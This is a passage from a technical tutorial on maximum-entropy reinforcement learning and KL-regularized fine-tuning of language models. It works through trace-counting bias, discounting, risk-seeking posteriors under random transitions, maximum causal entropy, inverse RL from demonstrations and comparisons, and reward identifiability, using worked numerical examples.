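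$$P(z) = \frac{n(z)\exp(r(z)/\beta)}{\sum_{z'} n(z')\exp(r(z')/\beta)}$$

Suppose three traces lead to the correct answer, which has reward 1, and ten lead to a wrong answer with reward 0. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $3e \approx 8.15$ and 10, so the soft-optimal policy is right only 45% of the time, even though each correct trace is more likely than each wrong one. At $\beta = 0.5$ it is right 69% of the time. Having $n(z)$ traces that end in answer $z$ acts like an extra reward of $\beta\log n(z)$, so the correct answer is more likely only when its reward exceeds the wrong answer's by more than $\beta\log(10/3)$, about $1.2\beta$. Every distinct trace that ends in an answer adds to that answer's probability, including traces that differ only in wording or padding.

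Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train models to reason from examples of expert answers. They show that under a KL penalty, an answer's optimal probability is proportional to its total probability under the reference policy times $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reference policy in the example gave the correct answer 30% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would give it 54% of the time, however many traces led to it.

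The penalty also fixes how probability is divided among traces. In *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) prove a result about training on final answers which implies that the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every trace to a given answer by the same factor. If the reference policy makes one trace twice as likely as another with the same answer, the optimal policy keeps that ratio, so a reward for the answer alone cannot favour sound reasoning over a lucky guess that reaches the same answer.

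The same counting problem arises when different orders of actions build the same object. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) wanted to propose varied candidate drugs by sampling molecules in proportion to a positive score, which plays the role of $\exp(r/\beta)$. They proved that a policy that treats the possible action sequences as a tree produces each molecule in proportion to its score times the number of ways to build it. Large molecules can be built in many more orders, so they become exponentially more likely than small ones with the same score.

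Their solution, the generative flow network (GFlowNet), treats probability as a flow through the states. The flow into each state must equal the flow out, and the flow ending at each finished molecule must equal its score. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to these flows samples each molecule in proportion to its score, however many paths lead to it.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning can achieve the same result with a corrected reward. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, recast GFlowNet training this way and found that standard soft reinforcement-learning algorithms could compete with established GFlowNet methods. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, extended the correction to rewards that arrive at any point along the path.

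The correction requires a backward probability $P_B(s \mid s')$, which can be any distribution over the states that could come immediately before $s'$. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ adds $\beta\log P_B(s \mid s')$ to the reward, which is zero or negative. After exponentiation, the weight of a path to object $x$ is $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ times the product of the backward probabilities along it. This product is the probability of tracing $x$ back to the start along that path, so the products for all paths to $x$ add up to 1. The total weight of $x$ is therefore $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$.

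Deleu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three molecules, one of which can be built in two orders and the others in only one. If all three have the same reward, the uncorrected policy produces the first molecule with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. Assigning a backward probability of 1/2 to each of the first molecule's two possible predecessors halves the weight of both paths to it, so all three molecules have probability 1/3.

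Whole texts need no correction because each partial text has exactly one predecessor, so every backward probability is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Many traces can lead to the same answer, however, so answers do need a correction. In principle, the same method would work if we treated each answer as a final state with all its traces as predecessors. But it would need a probability distribution over those traces, which is hard to construct when nobody can list them.

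### Discounting

The telescoping works because each intermediate soft value enters the sum with equal and opposite weights. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards and entropy bonuses count for less, and the soft Q-value becomes $r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. The product along a trajectory is now

$$\pi(\tau) = \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau) - V(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

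The intermediate soft values no longer cancel, so two trajectories with the same total reward can have different probabilities. Using the discounted total reward in the exponential does not fix this, as the four completions show at $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target without a discount | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Soft-optimal policy with the discount | 0.583 | 0.194 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
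| Proportional to exp(discounted reward) | 0.565 | 0.210 | 0.113 | 0.113 |

The effect is small here because the reward is only one step away from the first choice, but it can be severe in long texts. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a score that arrives 500 steps after the first token has less than 1% of its full weight when the model chooses that token.

Levine notes that discounting is equivalent to ending the trajectory with probability $1-\gamma$ after each action, with no further reward. This restores the telescoping for the distribution that weights each trajectory by the environment's probabilities times $\exp(R/\beta)$. In the example, AA has weight $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, AB has 1.8, and BA and BB have 0.9 each, so the full-length completions are again in the ratio 6:2:1:1. The two trajectories that stop after a single token have weight 0.1 each.

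However, no policy can produce this distribution. Under it, a trajectory that begins with A reaches a second token with probability 7.2/7.3, or 98.6%, but the actual probability is 90% under any policy. A trajectory has zero value after it stops, so the soft-optimal policy's soft Q-values are still $r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$, and the completions that reach full length have the probabilities in the middle row of the table. RLHF implementations usually avoid this problem by leaving out the discount, but it also occurs whenever the next state is partly random.

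## What changes when transitions are random

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or gamble. The gamble gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. If trajectory probabilities were proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$ at $\beta = 1$, winning the gamble would be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as losing it. But under any policy that gambles, losing is nine times as likely as winning. The policy controls only how often the agent gambles, so no policy can produce this distribution.

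Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a trajectory containing a transition of probability $\varepsilon$ cannot have a probability above $\varepsilon$, however high its reward.

The earlier derivation breaks down where it replaced the entropy of whole trajectories with the policy's own entropy. With random transitions and a fixed start,

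$$-\log q(\tau) = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The maximum-entropy objective includes only the first sum. Gleave and Toyer warn that rewarding both sums would favour actions with uncertain outcomes. At $\beta = 1$, an action leading to one of 1,000 equally likely states would earn a bonus of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ for randomness that did not come from the policy.

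Another possible fix is to multiply $\exp(R/\beta)$ by the transition probabilities. The resulting distribution can be derived in its own right, but it leads to reckless behaviour.

### Optimality variables

Control as inference treats the choice of actions as a problem in probability. In Levine's version, each step has an extra yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal". Its probability is the exponentiated reward:

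$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t)/\beta)$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. If the rewards have an upper bound, subtracting that bound from every reward makes them all zero or negative, and this changes nothing else when all trajectories have the same length.

We then suppose that every step was optimal and ask which trajectory probably occurred. If all actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution

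$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O} = 1) \propto \left[\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)$$

When transitions are deterministic, the product in brackets is 1 for every possible trajectory, so the posterior is the target distribution. *FLAG* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from this construction to derive a training method for simulated robots.

*Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2021) interprets optimality as survival. At each step the trajectory ends with probability $1 - \exp(r/\beta)$, and the posterior is the distribution over trajectories that survive to the end.

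Subtracting 10 from every reward gives −9 for the sure option, 0 for a win and −20 for a loss. At $\beta = 1$, the survival probabilities are 0.000123, 1 and 0.000000002, respectively. Out of a million agents that choose at random, 500,000 take the sure option and about 62 of them survive. Another 50,000 gamble and win, and all of them survive. The remaining 450,000 gamble and lose, and almost certainly none of them survive, so about 99.9% of the survivors gambled.

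These survivors were lucky, and a policy that copies their choice does not reproduce that luck. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) analyses the common practice of training a policy to imitate the actions in successful trajectories. He distinguishes how often successful trajectories visited each state from how often the imitating policy will visit it. These frequencies are the same in deterministic settings such as text generation, but they can differ when transitions are random.

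Russo also proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. Consistent with this theorem, imitating the survivors in the gamble doubles the survival rate from 5% to 10%. But it lowers the expected reward from −3.5, for an agent that chooses at random, to −7.99. This can happen because survival measures the average of the exponentiated reward, which one large win can dominate. Whether the posterior's action probabilities are an "optimal policy" therefore depends on the definition of "optimal". *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) stresses that the optimality here comes from the condition $\mathcal{O} = 1$ and not from minimising a cost.

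### The optimistic backup

Backward induction also gives the posterior's action probabilities. The weight of an action is its own exponentiated reward times the average weight of the states that may follow:

$$\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta) = \exp(r(s,a)/\beta)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\exp(V(s')/\beta)$$

Taking logarithms gives the backup, the rule that carries values from later states to earlier ones:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp(V(s')/\beta)\right]$$

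The formula for $V(s)$ is unchanged. If only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the deterministic equation $Q = r + V(s')$.

When an action has several possible next states, the exponential puts most of the weight on the best one. The gamble's average reward is −8, but its value under this backup is $\log(0.1e^{10} + 0.9e^{-10}) = 7.70$. The sure option is worth 1, so the posterior probability of gambling is $e^{7.70}/(e^{7.70} + e)$, or 99.9%. If the policy used the average reward instead, it would gamble with probability $e^{-8}/(e^{-8} + e)$, or about 0.01%.

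When the possible next values differ little compared with $\beta$, the backup is approximately

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[V(s')]}{2\beta}$$

The last term is a bonus for risk that grows as the temperature $\beta$ falls. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the exact backup approaches the value of the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Unlike with deterministic transitions, lowering the temperature therefore does not bring the posterior closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

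| $\beta$ | Probability of gambling under the posterior | Probability of gambling using the average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9999% | 0.0000015% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.012% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 35.3% | 28.9% |

The posterior is risk-seeking because supposing that every step was optimal changes the transition probabilities as well as the action probabilities. By Bayes' rule, they become

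$$p(s' \mid s,a,\mathcal{O}=1) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\exp(V(s')/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp(V(s')/\beta)\right]}$$

The agent's chance of losing, given that it gambles, falls from 90% to about one in 54 million. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes this as the next state "conspiring" to make good outcomes more likely.

The same distribution solves an optimisation problem in which the agent may alter the transitions, with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the altered process from the original. Arriojas and colleagues call this the unconstrained problem and study it because it matches a problem in physics about random processes conditioned on rare events. In the gamble, making a 10% chance of winning almost certain incurs a penalty of $\log 10 = 2.30$, which leaves $10 - 2.30 = 7.70$.

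This penalty depends on the probability of winning, and hardly at all on the size of the loss. If losing gave a reward of −1,000,000 instead of −10, the posterior would still assign 99.9% probability to gambling. Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe path to a goal and a shortcut. The shortcut leads half the time to the goal, which has a reward of 1, and otherwise to a state with a reward of −100. At $\beta = 1$, the model values the shortcut as if it always reached the goal, minus a penalty of $\log 2$, so it can favour the shortcut if discounting lowers the value of the slower path enough.

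### Fixing the transitions

The remedy is to optimise only over the trajectory distributions $p_\pi$ that a policy $\pi$ can produce. Their transition probabilities are the same as those in the unnormalised posterior, so they cancel in the KL divergence between $p_\pi$ and the posterior. What remains is the maximum-entropy objective:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \mathcal{O}=1)\big)$$

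Here $Z$ is the sum, over all trajectories, of their transition probabilities times $\exp(R/\beta)$. Levine identifies this as structured variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. In this case, the transitions must keep their true probabilities.

The identity looks like the one for deterministic transitions, but now there may be no policy that makes the KL divergence zero. In the gamble, $\log Z$ is 7.70 and the best score is 1.0001, so even the best policy has a divergence of 6.70 from the posterior. An agent that used the posterior's action probabilities would score only −7.98.

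Backward induction on this objective gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

with the same formulas as before for $V$ and the policy. The average over next states is now an ordinary average because the policy must choose before it learns which state will follow. By Jensen's inequality, the ordinary average never exceeds the optimistic version, and the two are equal only when every possible next state has the same value.

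Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, reached the same equations while modelling how people and machines make decisions, and Ziebart developed the principle in his doctoral thesis that year. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen so far:

$$\mathcal{H}(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_t \mathcal{H}(A_t \mid S_{0:t}, A_{0:t-1})$$

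Ordinary conditional entropy, by contrast, measures the uncertainty in the actions given the whole sequence of states, including later ones. In the gamble, the final state shows whether the agent gambled, so the conditional entropy is zero under any policy. The causal entropy is the entropy of the choice itself, which is $\log 2$ for an agent that gambles with probability 1/2. Causal entropy equals the undiscounted entropy bonus in the maximum-entropy objective.

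Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among predictors that see each state only as it arrives, the maximum-causal-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens. The worst case ranges over all behaviour that matches certain observed averages. They note that models that average over future states afterwards lack this guarantee. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that when transitions are deterministic, the causal model is identical to the 2008 model, which normalises once over whole trajectories.

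### The correction factor

Fixing the transitions gives a sensible policy, but its trajectories no longer follow the exponential formula. Along a trajectory from a fixed start, the product of the policy's probabilities is

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t] - V(s_t)\Big)\right)$$

The sum contains the expected value of each next state, but subtracts the value of the state that actually occurred, so the terms no longer cancel. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the two:

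$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t]$$

Including the transition probabilities and setting $V(s_T) = 0$ gives

$$p_{\pi^*}(\tau) = \left[\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\right]\exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau) - V(s_0)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t\delta_t\right)$$

The last factor, the correction, lowers the probability of trajectories in which chance turned out better than expected and raises it where chance turned out worse. In the gamble, the expected value of the next state is −8, so $\delta$ is 18 after a win and −2 after a loss. The reward minus $\delta$ is −8 in both cases, so the correction exactly removes the effect of luck, and winning and losing keep their true odds of one to nine.

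Some randomness is harmless. If a tool prints the current time and the time is irrelevant to the task, the soft value is the same after every possible output, so $\delta_t$ is zero. Random prompts are also harmless, because each prompt has its own partition function. So is a noisy grader, if scoring is the last step and we leave the score out of the trajectory. The policy then produces each completion with probability proportional to $\exp(\bar{r}/\beta)$, where $\bar{r}$ is the completion's average score.

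When the gaps are not zero, they can accumulate. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with probability at least 90%, their total is at most four times the square root of the sum of their variances.

Suppose a conversation contains ten replies, and each shifts the soft value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total shift then has a standard deviation of 1.58. At $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of that size changes the trajectory's probability by a factor of about seven million, so even modest randomness can make the uncorrected formula useless at low temperatures.

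### Tools, users and other agents

Single-turn text generation has deterministic transitions because the model writes every token after the prompt. When a tool or a person also adds text, transitions are deterministic only if the history determines that text.

Code execution often passes this test, because the same code usually gives the same output, which makes the correction zero. Xiong and colleagues were therefore able to extend DPO, the method that trains directly on comparisons, to several turns for models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. Their version adds up the log-probabilities of the model's own tokens and leaves out the tool's. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 77.5% to 83.9%. They say the method is valid only for deterministic transitions, and that replies from a person or another language model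 would bias it. Correcting the bias would require a separate network to estimate the soft values.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that deterministic environments cover most practical cases of training with automatic checkers, such as symbolic verification of answers and code run on fixed tests. For the other cases, it represents the environment's random reply as a fixed function of the history and some random noise. This works for bounding how well training generalises, but it does not restore the exponential formula, because the model receives only the resulting replies, after it has acted. If the model could condition on the noise in advance, each draw would define a deterministic tree with its own partition function.

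A conversation can also be deterministic if one side follows a script. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to correct their own mistakes. A checker marks each answer, and after a wrong one the model always receives the same message, such as "Incorrect, please try again". The possible exchanges then form a longer tree, and Mu and colleagues prove that the optimal distribution over exchanges is proportional to the reference policy's probability times $\exp(R/\beta)$. Their reward is smaller when the correct answer comes later, but the result still holds because this discount applies to the reward and not to the KL penalty, so it only changes the definition of $R$.

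Mu and colleagues sample exchanges from the reference policy, weight each by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and train the model to imitate the weighted sample. If replies were random, this procedure would teach the model the posterior's action probabilities, because the luckiest exchanges would get the largest weights. In the gamble, with an even reference policy, it would produce an agent that gambles 99.9% of the time. Maximising $J(\pi)$ on the policy's own samples avoids this because wins and losses then count in proportion to their true frequencies.

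Agents that browse the web or talk to customers usually face random replies. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, model them as deterministic within a turn and random at the end of each turn, when a user or tool responds. They find the same leftover value terms, so the log-probabilities of an optimal policy and its reference no longer reveal the total reward of a trajectory. But the relation at a single step survives:

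$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here the reference policy is part of the objective, and $Q$ leaves out the KL penalty for the current action. The equation holds with random transitions because it compares actions before the next state is drawn. Oh and colleagues use the left-hand side to score an agent's steps without training a separate reward model. In tests on five benchmarks with four model families, this score predicted success and selected good trajectories better than measures of the model's confidence, and outperformed trained reward models. The equation assumes an optimal policy, which a trained model only approximates, so the tests are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

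Another agent's choices also act as random transitions, as long as that agent's policy stays fixed. If both agents are learning, the transition probabilities each one faces change as the other trains. Ziebart and colleagues encountered this problem in a pursuit game with three agents, whose goals and policies they had to infer from the agents' behaviour. They updated one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, and accepted that the result might not be optimal.

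## Where the exponential form comes from

The exponential formula is optimal for a policy that earns a bonus for entropy, but that does not explain why anyone should want the bonus. Researchers have also derived the formula by predicting behaviour from a few observed averages, by modelling people who make random errors, and by preparing for a reward that may be wrong. The first two derivations explain why the formula might describe people, but only the third gives a reason for a policy to act at random.

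### Matching demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS records from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They wanted a distribution over routes with the same average features as the drivers' routes.

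Many distributions can have the same averages. Suppose we know only that a writer's two-token texts contain 1.5 As on average. A writer who produces AA half the time and AB the other half fits this, and so does one who produces AA three times out of four and BB otherwise. Ziebart and colleagues chose among such distributions using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced in 1957. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known averages, on the grounds that any other would add preferences that the averages don't support.

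Let $f(\tau)$ be the list of features of trajectory $\tau$, and $\tilde f$ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $\mathcal{H}(q)$ subject to $\sum_\tau q(\tau)f(\tau) = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\tau q(\tau) = 1$. With multipliers $\theta$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total probability, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\log q(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}$$

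This is the target distribution, with $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$ in place of $R(\tau)/\beta$. The multipliers now serve as reward weights, although the derivation started without a reward. Demonstrations determine only the ratio of reward to temperature, so setting $\beta = 1$ here is a convention.

In the two-token example, the only feature is the number of As. The solution is $\theta = \ln 3$, which gives AA a probability of 9/16, AB and BA 3/16 each, and BB 1/16. This distribution has an entropy of 1.125, compared with 0.693 and 0.562 for the two writers above.

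The weights rarely have a simple formula, so researchers find them by maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau q_\theta(\tau)f(\tau)$$

The second term of the gradient is the derivative of $\log Z$, which equals the average features under the current weights. The gradient is therefore the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. At $\theta = 0$, the example model's texts contain one A on average, so the gradient is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ and the weight on A rises until the two averages are equal.

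Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same gradient and note that the objective is concave, so any local maximum is also global. With a neural-network reward $r_\theta$, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be concave, but its gradient has the same form. It is the average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ over the demonstrations minus its average over the learner's own behaviour. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit the size of each reward update so that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls if the policy is computed exactly.

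Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with one that applies a softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-values at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first road. The junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

On 7,403 test trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the actual route on 53% of trips. The exponential form therefore described these drivers somewhat better than the alternatives did, but far from perfectly.

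None of this is a reason to act randomly. For example, a passenger who wants the best route doesn't need a random sample of the routes drivers take.

### Noisy choice

The same formula describes someone who always picks the option that seems best but misjudges how good each one is. Suppose option $i$ has utility $u_i$ and the person perceives $u_i + \beta G_i$, where the $G_i$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(G \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$.

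To find the probability of each choice, define $T_i = \exp(-(u_i + \beta G_i)/\beta)$. The option with the highest perceived utility has the smallest $T_i$. Since $P(e^{-G} > t) = P(G < -\log t) = e^{-t}$, each $T_i$ behaves like the waiting time until an alarm rings, when the alarm rings at a constant rate $\lambda_i = e^{u_i/\beta}$. The person chooses the option whose alarm rings first, which is option $i$ with probability

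$$\int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\prod_{j\neq i}e^{-\lambda_j t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j} = \frac{\exp(u_i/\beta)}{\sum_j\exp(u_j/\beta)}$$

This is a softmax, and it is the target distribution if the options are whole completions and the utilities are rewards. Such a person chooses the option that seems best, and its perceived utility is on average $\beta\log\sum_j \exp(u_j/\beta) + 0.577\beta$. Apart from the constant $0.577\beta$, this average is the soft value.

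With two options, dividing through by one of the exponentials gives $\sigma((u_1-u_2)/\beta)$, the Bradley–Terry formula with scores $u/\beta$. Human comparisons and the target distribution are therefore closely related. At $\beta = 1$ the log-probability of a completion under the target is $r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ cancels between two completions of the same prompt. As Swamy and colleagues observe, this gives

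$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log p^*(y_1 \mid x) - \log p^*(y_2 \mid x)\big) = \frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p^*(y_1 \mid x)+p^*(y_2 \mid x)}$$

In the example with four completions, AA has probability 0.6 and AB has 0.2, so an annotator whose choices follow the formula prefers AA to AB 75% of the time.

At any other temperature, the difference in log-probability must be multiplied by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target makes AA $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times as likely as AB, but the annotator still prefers AA only three times out of four.

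The two temperatures need not be equal. If the annotators' errors have scale $\beta_h$, the fitted reward is $u/\beta_h$ plus a constant. Training then divides this reward by the developer's chosen $\beta$, so the target is proportional to $\exp(u/(\beta_h\beta))$. Doubling the annotators' noise halves every gap between scores, which flattens the target as much as doubling $\beta$ would. If a developer switches to more careful annotators and keeps $\beta$ fixed, the target becomes more concentrated.

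### Uncertain goals and adversarial rewards

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* describes two situations in which acting randomly is optimal. In one, an agent has only a belief $p(\tau)$ about which trajectory will succeed, and it repeats the same policy until it succeeds. If the policy samples the right trajectory $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$, success takes $1/q(\tau)$ attempts on average, so the agent should minimise the expected number of attempts, $\sum_\tau p(\tau)/q(\tau)$. Minimising this with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint $\sum_\tau q(\tau) = 1$ gives $q(\tau) \propto \sqrt{p(\tau)}$. This is the soft-optimal distribution at $\beta = 1$ for the reward $R(\tau) = \tfrac12\log p(\tau)$.

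In one of the paper's examples, a doctor treats an unknown illness with one of two treatments, which have an 80% and a 20% chance of being the right one. A doctor who always prescribes the likelier treatment never cures the patients who need the other, so the expected number of visits is infinite. Choosing evenly or in proportion to these probabilities takes two visits on average. The square-root rule prescribes the likelier treatment two times out of three and takes 1.8 visits on average.

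However, a doctor who remembered the first failure would switch treatments and need only 1.2 visits on average. The result supports randomness only when each attempt is made without memory of earlier ones, as when a user resubmits a prompt to a language model until a usable answer appears. It also requires a reward of exactly half the log-belief, and the paper notes that its proof does not show how to obtain one.

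In the other situation an adversary chooses the reward after seeing the policy. Take a single choice at $\beta = 1$, and let the adversary replace $r(a)$ with $r(a) - \log q(a)$ for any distribution $q$. By Gibbs' inequality, $-\sum_a\pi(a)\log q(a)$ is smallest when $q = \pi$, so

$$\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(a) - \log q(a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

The maximum-entropy objective is thus the worst expected reward over this set. With rewards of 2 and 1, the soft-optimal policy picks the better option 73.1% of the time. The adversary's most damaging choice of rewards from the set then makes both options worth 2.313, so the agent can't gain by changing its policy. If the agent always picked the better option, the adversary could limit its expected reward to 2.

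Since $-\log q(a)$ is never negative, every reward in the set is at least as high as the original. The adversary decides only where to be generous. A reward model that overrates some answers, a common worry in RLHF, falls outside the set. The same inequality still gives a weaker guarantee for any true reward $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)] \ge J(\pi) - \log\sum_a\exp(r(a)-u(a))$$

If the option scored 2 is really worth 1, the deduction is $\log(e+1) = 1.313$, and the policy is certain to get a reward of exactly 1. In the later paper, Eysenbach and Levine define their set of tolerable rewards by capping the average of this deduction over the states the policy visits.

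The paper also proves a result about changes in the environment, but it requires training on a different, pessimistic reward. This reward is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. The entropy term is hard to estimate unless the environment is equally random everywhere.

In experiments on four simulated control tasks, only maximum-entropy training did well under the worst reward in the set. But that reward is $r - \log\pi$, whose average is the maximum-entropy objective, so only that method had trained for what the test measured. A second test is more convincing. A simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Both methods succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still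 succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

### What a learned reward settles

Comparisons determine the scores only up to one constant per prompt, but that constant cancels in the target, as shown earlier. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the comparisons therefore determine the target completely once the developer has chosen $\beta$. They don't determine how answers to different prompts compare, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better.

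When rewards arrive at individual steps, more remains open. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero at the end of a trajectory, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based reward shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. Without a discount, the added terms telescope and the total reward changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, a constant for each prompt. The earlier example, which moved $\ln 4$ of reward from the second token to the first when the first was A, is shaping with $\Phi(\text{A}) = \ln 4$.

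*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows what unlimited data would reveal about rewards if people chose exactly by the softmax rule with a known level of noise. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine rewards only for steps that some trajectory can reach, and only up to shaping with a potential that is the same at every starting state. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible step.

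If judges never made errors, their comparisons would show only which trajectory is better. When their errors follow a softmax, the frequency of those errors also shows how much better it is, and the target distribution depends on that difference.

Observing a policy instead of comparisons leaves a similar gap. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy $\pi$ with no zero probabilities and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with soft value $v$:

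$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to recover from the policy. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because its probabilities in each state add up to one, so $n$ values remain undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from this count and covers how far additional experts can reduce the number of undetermined values. Cao and colleagues show that two soft-optimal agents with the same reward determine that reward up to a single constant if their environments or discount rates differ suitably.

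As the section on soft Bellman equations showed, a text-generation policy determines the total reward of each completion up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO uses a version of this relation that includes a reference policy. The policy does not determine how the total reward is divided among the tokens.

Random transitions make the ambiguity more dangerous, because a soft-optimal policy depends only on the average reward of each action's outcomes. The earlier gamble paid 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, for an average of −8. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could conclude that winning and losing are both worth −8. If the chance of winning then rose to 90%, the true average would be 8, but an agent trained on the inferred reward would still favor refusing. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward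 inferred in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another wherever their transitions differ. Comparing a winning trajectory with a losing one would remove this particular ambiguity.

### Are people softmax choosers?

All of these results assume that the data came from softmax choices. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly softmax, so reward-learning methods often assume a false model of their data.

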